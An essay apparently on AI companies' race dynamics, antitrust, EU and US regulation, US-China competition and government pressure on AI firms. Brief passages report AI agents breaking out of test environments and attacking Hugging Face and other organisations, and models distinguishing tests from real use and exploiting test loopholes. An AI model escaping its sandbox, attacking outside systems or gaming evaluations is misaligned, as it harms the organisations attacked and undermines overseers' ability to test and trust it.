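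Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust guidance or protection AI companies need to cooperate on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because it could become a cover for ordinary collusion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) contains disagreement over whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety agreements or whether the agencies need to say more.

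In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem, with joint research and an exchange of patents. The government alleged that they had used it to keep any of them from moving ahead of the rest. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. A pause in AI would be meant to delay a danger rather than its remedy, but an agreement to slow capabilities could also slow safety work if both depended on the same models.

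Customers sued four AI companies in September, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The companies' shared public support for a slowdown is not a contract, and their continued releases make it hard to argue that they carried one out. Even so, the suit gives each company a reason to say less about when it would slow down, which its rivals need to know.

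### The sceptics' case

Some officials and commentators doubt that AI companies want a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which the administration saw as an attempt to keep competitors out. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

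Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on its terms. If every company had to pay for expensive audits before training any model, start-ups would suffer most. A ceiling on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. The proposal by Altman and Brockman sounds like a ceiling, but until they say how high it should be, nobody can tell which companies it would hold back. An agreement among the leaders to keep their current ranking would be the most suspicious, and a broad exemption might allow it.

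The companies' plans to sell shares are another reason for doubt. Anthropic's prospectus, which leaked in September, described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies must disclose serious risks, so the warning proves little about their motives. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay did not mean going without new money. Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to dismiss as advertising, because Amodei announced it eleven days after the shares began trading, when bad news about the next model could have lowered their price.

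The sceptics in government also help to create the behaviour they complain about. If officials refuse to permit a joint limit and Congress does not impose one, a company can only slow down alone, and its rivals may then pass it. A company that is reluctant to do that might still accept a common rule. The companies could give better evidence of sincerity by accepting a narrow permission instead of a broad exemption, and by letting the government choose the limits and publish any agreement.

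Other critics think the companies are sincere but want far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a deal among American companies could not provide enough time. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

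## Whether national law can end a race between companies

A government can impose an agreement on AI companies, so they do not have to reach one themselves. Congress could order all five American frontier companies to stop at the same level of capability, and a court could fine or close any that refused. Nobody can do this to the United States and China. Jervis's account of the security dilemma starts from anarchy, so this difference is the strongest reason to doubt that the theory applies to companies. But a government that could end a race may also let it continue, or pass a law with penalties that cost companies less than compliance would.

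### How a common rule changes the game

In an earlier example, a company with a six-month lead lost $2 billion by testing its model for two extra months, because its rivals did not wait. If the law makes every company test for two months, the company keeps its six-month lead and earns the same $6 billion two months later. At an interest rate of 15% a year, that delay costs it about $150 million, compared with the $2 billion it lost by testing alone.

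The company could still gain by cheating. If it skipped the tests while its rivals obeyed, it would have eight months ahead of them instead of six, worth an extra $2 billion. A company that raced only out of fear would not want to cheat, as long as it believed that its rivals were obeying. A company that wants their customers needs a further reason, and the law has to supply it with a penalty. Cutting safety stops paying when

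chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cutting safety.

The European Union's AI Act has the largest fines of any AI law now in force. Article 101 sets the maximum fine for companies that make general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The table compares this with a gain of €2 billion from being first.

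| Chance of being caught | Expected cost of the maximum fine | Fine needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €600 million | €2 billion, or 10% of turnover |
| 50% | €300 million | €4 billion, or 20% of turnover |
| 25% | €150 million | €8 billion, or 40% of turnover |

Even a company certain to pay the maximum fine would come out €1.4 billion ahead. The EU can fine cartel members up to 10% of their turnover, but a fine of that size would only just cancel the gain if the Commission caught every offender.

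The maximum fine depends on turnover, so it is the weakest deterrent for the companies with the most reason to hurry. Alphabet's annual revenue is more than $400 billion, so the Commission could fine Google over $12 billion for the same offence if it counted the whole group's turnover. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have little to sell besides their models, would face far smaller fines.

A fine may also come too late. The Commission opened an investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the last appeal in 2024. AI companies can gain and lose a lead several times in the seven years it took to impose that fine.

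A penalty too small to stop all cheating can still change the game. In the philosophy teacher's model, suppose that winning is worth €10 billion, losing costs €10 billion, a disaster costs €90 billion, and the winner has a 5% chance of causing one. Building is then worth €5 billion more than holding back if the rival holds back, and €9.5 billion more if the rival builds. An expected penalty of €6 billion would turn this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each company does better to hold back if its rival does too. Only an expected penalty above €9.5 billion would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

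### What Europe can do

The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on models that could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires their makers to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 93 lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and demand safeguards when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern".

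Companies probably worry more about having a model withdrawn than about the fines. If a company made a quarter of its €20 billion in sales in Europe, a year's exclusion could cost it €5 billion. The Act limits racing to some extent, because a company that rushes out a dangerous model may be unable to sell it to Europeans. The Act does not limit how fast a company trains its models or how capable they become.

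Article 93 also offers a partial answer to the commitment problem. A company under scrutiny can propose its own safeguards, and the Commission can make them binding. Two rivals could each make binding commitments to the Commission and avoid a contract with each other that might break competition law. However, the procedure is for reducing particular risks from a model, and nobody has yet used it to slow a race.

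The Commission may soon test its powers on OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. Over the summer, AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's agents attacked three organisations. The Commission asked the companies about the breaches in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. It can fine the companies for misleading replies alone.

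However, both incidents happened during testing, and the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that some lawyers doubt the Act extends that far.

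The same question arises for models that a company uses only internally. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it sells. A model that answers customers' complaints would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a model that only helps to build its successor would qualify, although this use matters most if recursive self-improvement is the danger.

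### What American law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large companies must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state (usually within 15 days), and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It covers internal models more clearly than the European Act does, but it gives no official the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

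New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version without that ban, which was the part that could have limited racing.

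Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, describes both of these laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported all three because it thought legislators did not yet know enough about the risks to write good safety rules. Amodei argues in the essay that they now know enough to do so.

Disclosure may reassure rivals a little, but these laws reveal safety plans and accidents, not how fast a company is moving.

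Congress has passed no law that limits how companies train frontier models, and some politicians have tried to stop the states from acting in its place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not cancel those laws by itself, and the states kept passing more. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, expects Senate Democrats to propose a comprehensive AI law, though Trump could veto it.

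### What the new proposals would add

In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. By the end of November, he also wanted it to be able to block training. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) sets out a federal law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successors, and an agency could hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

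Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the earlier example of runaway growth, the leader's capability doubled in 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months because each model helped to build the next one faster. If every model had to wait three months before helping, and every doubling depended on that help, each doubling would take at least three months. The four doublings would take 15 months instead of about 11. Progress would still be very fast, but the doubling time could not keep shrinking.

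Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on companies to keep pace. If that is right, the gap between 14 days and 60 or 90 roughly measures how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. A less generous reading is that a company loses nothing by recommending a strict law it does not expect Congress to pass.

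Amodei considered two ways to control the pace of the industry: limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, and blocking models that pass a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer. A computing limit would slow careless and careful companies equally, whereas a capability threshold would let the company with the best safeguards go first, so companies would compete partly on safety. Parekh calls this arrangement "something close to a license to train." In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the law would enforce pacing even where the hazard was too low for profit-seeking firms to choose it themselves.

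A text that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was much weaker. Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that it would have required no licence for evaluators, let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. By the time an official could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, a court might be too late to prevent it.

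Amodei defended Anthropic on 7 December but admitted mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), some congressional offices had asked the company for legislative text, and its staff went further than he intended. He had not read the text. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) adds that he thought the clause on state laws was too broad, and that he now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. He promised that Anthropic would support bills containing the five measures.

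SB 27, a California bill introduced by Josh Becker, would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, make them spend a minimum on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in research. It might also limit how fast or how far capabilities advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB: California Bills AB 1 and SB 27*, supports the bill, though a year ago he would have thought such a bill too likely to do harm. In Gan's model, laboratories race by giving more of their computing power to capability research, so SB 27 would restrict almost exactly what they compete with. The bill includes the delay that Amodei asked for, but also the kind of computing limit he now likes less.

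The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A company that could never legally build superintelligence would have little reason to race towards it, at least inside the United States. Reason objected that the list of forbidden traits would criminalize some of today's AI systems. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

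| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Limits what companies can sell in Europe, but not how fast they train |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mainly disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | Mainly disclosure |
| Amodei's five measures | Outline | Would limit training and the use of new models in research |
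| Anthropic's leaked text | Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it | Would limit racing only when a catastrophe was imminent |
| California's SB 27 | Introduced | Would limit research computing and perhaps capability |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Would end the race to superintelligence in the United States |

### Regulators who know less than the companies

A penalty works only if somebody notices the offence, and companies know far more about their models than officials do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Tests before release have also become less reliable, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and exploit loopholes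 in the tests. A dangerous model might therefore pass every required test without the company knowing that it is dangerous.

Evaluators inside the companies would see more, but they may not stay independent. Karpf points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary would sooner or later apply for one. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that without such backing, AI evaluators would end up like the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who approved Enron's books before it collapsed.

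Some rules require less judgment from the regulator than others. To enforce a 90-day wait, an inspector has to find out when a company finished a model and what it used the model for, which should be in the company's computing records. To enforce a safety threshold, the inspector must also decide whether the model is safe, and nobody yet has a dependable way to do that. Amodei's preferred method would reward safety better than a computing limit, but it would therefore be harder to enforce and easier to dispute in court.

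The timing of the inspection matters as much. A law that applies only from release would miss dangers that arise earlier, as in the Hugging Face attack. Companies could also race in secret and leave the required tests until the end, when they would already have spent the money and be most reluctant to stop.

### Moving away, and writing the rules

A company can sometimes escape a rule by moving, as Uber did when it took its test cars from California to Arizona. Moving offices would not exempt an AI company from the EU's AI Act, which applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU. The company could instead stop offering its models there. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model may protect Europeans from its everyday faults, but not from a catastrophe that starts in a data centre in Texas.

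Companies would find the United States much harder to leave. The frontier companies have their staff, investors and most of their data centres there, and the government already controls exports of the most advanced chips. It could refuse to license chips for any foreign data centre that did not follow the same rules. California has less power over the companies. Four of the five have their headquarters in the state, but it cannot stop them from building data centres elsewhere, and a federal law could override state law. Other governments may still copy California. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI policy around the world.

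The companies may also prefer to stay and shape the law. Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Karpf had made a similar objection from the other side of politics in September, writing that Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already carries out. Such a rule would add little to Anthropic's costs but more to those of its rivals.

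The objection applies to some rules more than others. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million, so they burden the leaders and spare most start-ups. A 90-day wait would also burden Anthropic considerably, because it is one of the companies most likely to have a new model worth using. Licensed testing is more open to abuse, because a few licensed testers could charge more than a start-up could afford.

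Capture can also produce a law that is too weak. A company that faces strict rules in several states may welcome a mild federal law that overrides them, and the leaked text was closer to this than to a plan for keeping out newcomers. Amodei later addressed this problem directly, writing that any federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Voters and legislators can check whether Anthropic sticks to this position when it comments on bills.

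### A race inside another race

A government may understand that it could end a race between its companies and still refuse to act. If it slows its own companies, another country's companies may overtake them, and no authority stands above the two governments. The companies' race then continues because the state that could end it is in a race itself. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, because leaders have to bargain at home and abroad at once, and AI policy has the same structure.

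Suppose the United States and China each have companies racing at home, and the two races together create a 10% risk of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm to each country. A strict law in either country would cut the risk by four percentage points. A country that passed such a law alone would also fall behind the other, which would do it 6 units of harm. The table shows the result for the United States.

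| | China passes a strict law | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States passes a strict law** | −2 | −12 |
| **The United States does not** | −6 | −10 |

The United States does better by matching what it expects China to do, whether that is acting or doing nothing. This is a stag hunt between governments, and it can leave the companies racing even though each government could stop its own. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the United States also wants to get ahead. If being ahead were worth 6, the −6 in the table would rise to 0, and the government would leave its companies alone whatever China did.

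*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of a race to the bottom in regulation as well as in companies' safety practices. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win the AI race. A government's fear of losing to China can keep American companies racing one another even when none of them is thinking about China.

The reply is that a country suffers the loss from falling behind only if it falls behind. The United States can regulate all five American frontier companies, and it has most of the leading models and far more advanced chips than China. Chinese models trail by an average of seven months. If a strict law used up only part of that lead, the −12 in the table would become −6, and passing the law would be the better choice whatever China did. Amodei makes roughly this argument. In Mowshowitz's summary, the American advantage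 is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and the government has other ways to hold China back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, and recommends that the United States work on safety both on its own and jointly.

A single 90-day wait would use up about three months of the seven-month lead. If every new generation of models had to wait and China's companies kept their pace, the lead would be gone by the third generation. The lead would last longer if those companies depend on copying American models, but a national law is still more likely to gain months than the years Lifland thinks necessary.

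Gaining even those months requires a government that wants them. A federal law needs either the signature of President Trump, whose view of the matter is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress.

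## Companies that cite China, and governments that press companies

American AI companies helped create the fear of losing to China that now makes the US government reluctant to slow them down. They have warned officials about China since at least 2017, usually while making a request of them. Officials who accept the warning then press the companies to work faster or with fewer restrictions, so the race between companies and the race between states intensify each other.

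Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". Abiri points out that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing the following year included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

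### What the companies asked for

In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the Trump administration invited comments on its coming AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) sent a long list of requests and cited China throughout. It wanted federal protection from state AI laws, making the accurate but incomplete argument that states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. It also wanted a secure right to train models on copyrighted material. If Chinese developers could use all such material and Americans could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Its other requests included loans, tax credits and public guarantees for data centres.

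OpenAI's copyright claim was the weakest. Data is an expense, like chips, and OpenAI did not show that paying for it would end the American lead. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate sites, and no Chinese company overtook it as a result.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains many of the same requests but names China only in a passage about patents. Google, one of the largest American cloud providers, asked for export controls that burden those providers less. It also warned that some older technology in government offices was a security risk, and complained about suppliers that bundle their products. Google probably had Microsoft in mind, so a company can also cite national security against a domestic competitor.

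Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta calling open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time and did not want export controls on them. Platformer observes that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was well known. Meta did not mention that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

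Anthropic (2025) put more weight on tighter chip controls. It urged the government to restrict the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China under the existing rules, because the chip is well suited to reinforcement learning. Tighter controls would not lose Anthropic any customers in China, where it does not sell Claude, and would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips. Anthropic also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and much wider use of AI in government, which would help its business more directly. In its May 2026 paper, it asked the government to close another gap in export law, which covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Chinese companies can therefore rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

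Nvidia, by contrast, opposes export controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that they will encourage Chinese companies to make their own chips and shut American ones out, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia also has an obvious financial interest. In August 2025 its finance chief said it could sell up to $5 billion of H20 chips in the coming quarter if political tensions eased, according to Fortune.

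The government restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 but signalled that summer that it might allow them. In December it let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China (Fortune). Nvidia had sold none by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, Huang said that Nvidia had conceded the Chinese market to Huawei and other local companies (Wccftech, *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*, 2026).

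That outcome fits Huang's warning. But Anthropic replies that China was subsidising its chipmakers years before the controls, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It adds that leading Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage a chief constraint. Both could be right, because the controls may slow Chinese AI now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later.

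The companies got some of what they wanted. The law firm Skadden (2025) noted that the Action Plan of July 2025 favoured open models but did not address copyright. Trump justified his December 2025 order against state AI laws much as the companies had. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by claiming that American leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains".

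| Policy | Who asked for it | How it would help them | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Fewer rules to follow | Issued an order against state laws, but Congress has not overridden them |
| A right to train on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Cheaper data | Left it out of the Action Plan |
| More power for data centres | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Faster expansion | Backed faster permits |
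| No export controls on open models | Meta | Freedom to publish Llama | Favoured open models |
| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic | Weaker Chinese competitors | Restricted the H20, then changed course |
| Freedom to sell chips to China | Nvidia | More sales | Allowed the H200 for approved customers |

Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that the companies did not all want the same things. They named the same rival but drew different conclusions, and each company's main request would have helped its own business. This doesn't prove they were insincere, since people often believe what suits them. A company's willingness to give something up is better evidence of its sincerity. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had forgone several hundred million dollars of revenue by refusing customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

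OpenAI's positions are harder to reconcile. In August 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. According to Transformer, the fund opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In November 2026 Brockman and Altman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes. An opponent could easily use the fund's own words to attack that proposal.

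### Whether talk of a race makes it real

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson argue that the contest with China has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for anyone to win it. They also think talk of a race "manufactures" a security dilemma, because it makes each country's investment look aggressive to the other.

The earlier game between the American and Chinese governments shows how this could happen. In that game, the United States expects to do better by passing a strict law only if it thinks China is at least one-third likely to pass one too. Suppose the true chance is 50%, but companies persuade American officials that it is 20%. The United States then doesn't pass the law. Chinese officials see this and have less reason to pass their own, so the chance may actually fall to 20%.

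China's published plans do not describe a race to superintelligence. In 2017 its government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which OpenAI recast in its submission as a determination "to overtake us by 2030". Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, concentrates on using AI across the economy and never mentions AGI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American competitors.

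A government with a secret crash programme would not announce it, so these documents prove little by themselves. Transformer's better evidence is that China has made no concerted effort to bring its computing power under central control, which a large state project to build AGI would require. But China is short of advanced chips, so it may lack the means for such a project more than the desire.

Each side tends to read the other's actions as hostile. Arbel and Tokson report that Vice President Vance warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The U.S. Action Plan begins by announcing a race for "global dominance", and at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the plan made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

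Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an even clearer case. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". The model is as hard to classify as offensive or defensive as most of Jervis's weapons, because it can find faults to exploit as well as to repair.

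The reply to the critics is that a danger can be real even if the people warning about it profit from the warning. Anthropic says that the Chinese army has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that the Chinese government uses AI to censor and monitor its citizens. This matters even if China isn't pursuing AGI, because its developers are only months behind and its army may soon have whatever American companies can build.

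Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead has some value, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the usual cost-benefit analysis. Their objection seems right. The Chinese army's use of AI is a reason to consider restricting chips, but anyone who cites it to exempt OpenAI from copyright or state safety laws needs to show how the exemption would reduce the danger.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

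In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide what the military may do within the law. Amodei replied that current models were too unreliable to control weapons alone, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

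Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. He also threatened to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, the law that could protect a joint pause. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

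OpenAI announced its own agreement that night, and xAI had accepted the department's terms a few days earlier. OpenAI agreed to allow all lawful uses, but Altman said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Critics doubted that the wording added much to existing law. Altman soon admitted that the hurried deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI negotiated clearer limits on surveillance.

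Until then Claude had been the only frontier model on the department's classified networks, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power. It lost much of that power once other companies were willing to take its place. A company acting alone can therefore keep its own model out of a use it considers dangerous, but it can't stop other companies from supplying theirs.

Companies also faced pressure against a race to the bottom. OpenAI responded by moving closer to Anthropic's limits, and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court. The day after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Some customers evidently liked the refusal, though they could not replace the military's demand for classified work.

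Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's ban and the designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, which the Constitution forbids. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The rulings left Anthropic barred from defence contracts but able to work with other agencies while the cases continued.

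When the government punished Anthropic, the company could appeal to a judge, which a state punished by a stronger state cannot do. The law therefore protected Anthropic from its own government as well as from its rivals. But the government had used its authority to remove limits on a dangerous technology, partly because of its own race with other states. Hegseth had said the military must accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", according to Arbel and Tokson.

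### The request to pause cryptography research

On 3 December, the New York Times reported that another part of the same department, the National Security Agency (NSA), had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Faisal adds that the alarm came from unpublished discoveries by the two companies, which suggested that AI might threaten today's encryption sooner than expected.

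OpenAI and Anthropic answered with a joint statement on 5 December but did not announce a pause. They had told the government about weaknesses that they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's effort to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial does not quite settle the matter, because the agency could have asked for a pause in one field without trying to slow AI as a whole.

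If the reports are right, the NSA avoided the problem that Anthropic had faced in February. It approached both leading companies, so neither had to worry that the other would carry on alone. The companies would also have given up little, since neither sells code-breaking. That makes this kind of pause much easier to arrange than a pause in training better models.

The reports name only two companies, so Google, a Chinese developer or a university might still find the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications but spies on foreign ones, so it may find an unrepaired weakness useful. Rivals would trust a public rule with an independent judge more easily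 than a private request from an intelligence agency.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They announced the channel and regular talks about AI's risks and benefits during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries will also speed up work on military crisis communications.

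The leaders themselves sounded less alike. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). They signed no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a plan. The talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

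A working channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a company's accident from becoming a conflict between states. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese hospital instead. Beijing might have taken this for an attack by the NSA, and Washington could have called early to explain what had happened.

But the federal government can pass on only what it knows. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and their own armed forces controlled those weapons. A private company would probably be the first to know about an AI accident. California's SB 53 usually gives the company 15 days to report an incident to the state rather than to the federal government. For a hotline to be useful, American companies would therefore have to report serious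 accidents to the federal government within hours. They might resist, because the report could expose a security failure to their rivals and to China.

The channel would also work only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The talks on assessing models may matter more to companies than the hotline. If both governments required similar tests before deployment, American companies could no longer argue that the tests held back only them. Even without an agreement, American officials could learn from their Chinese counterparts what China intends to require, and would rely less for that information on companies that gain from saying China will never slow down.
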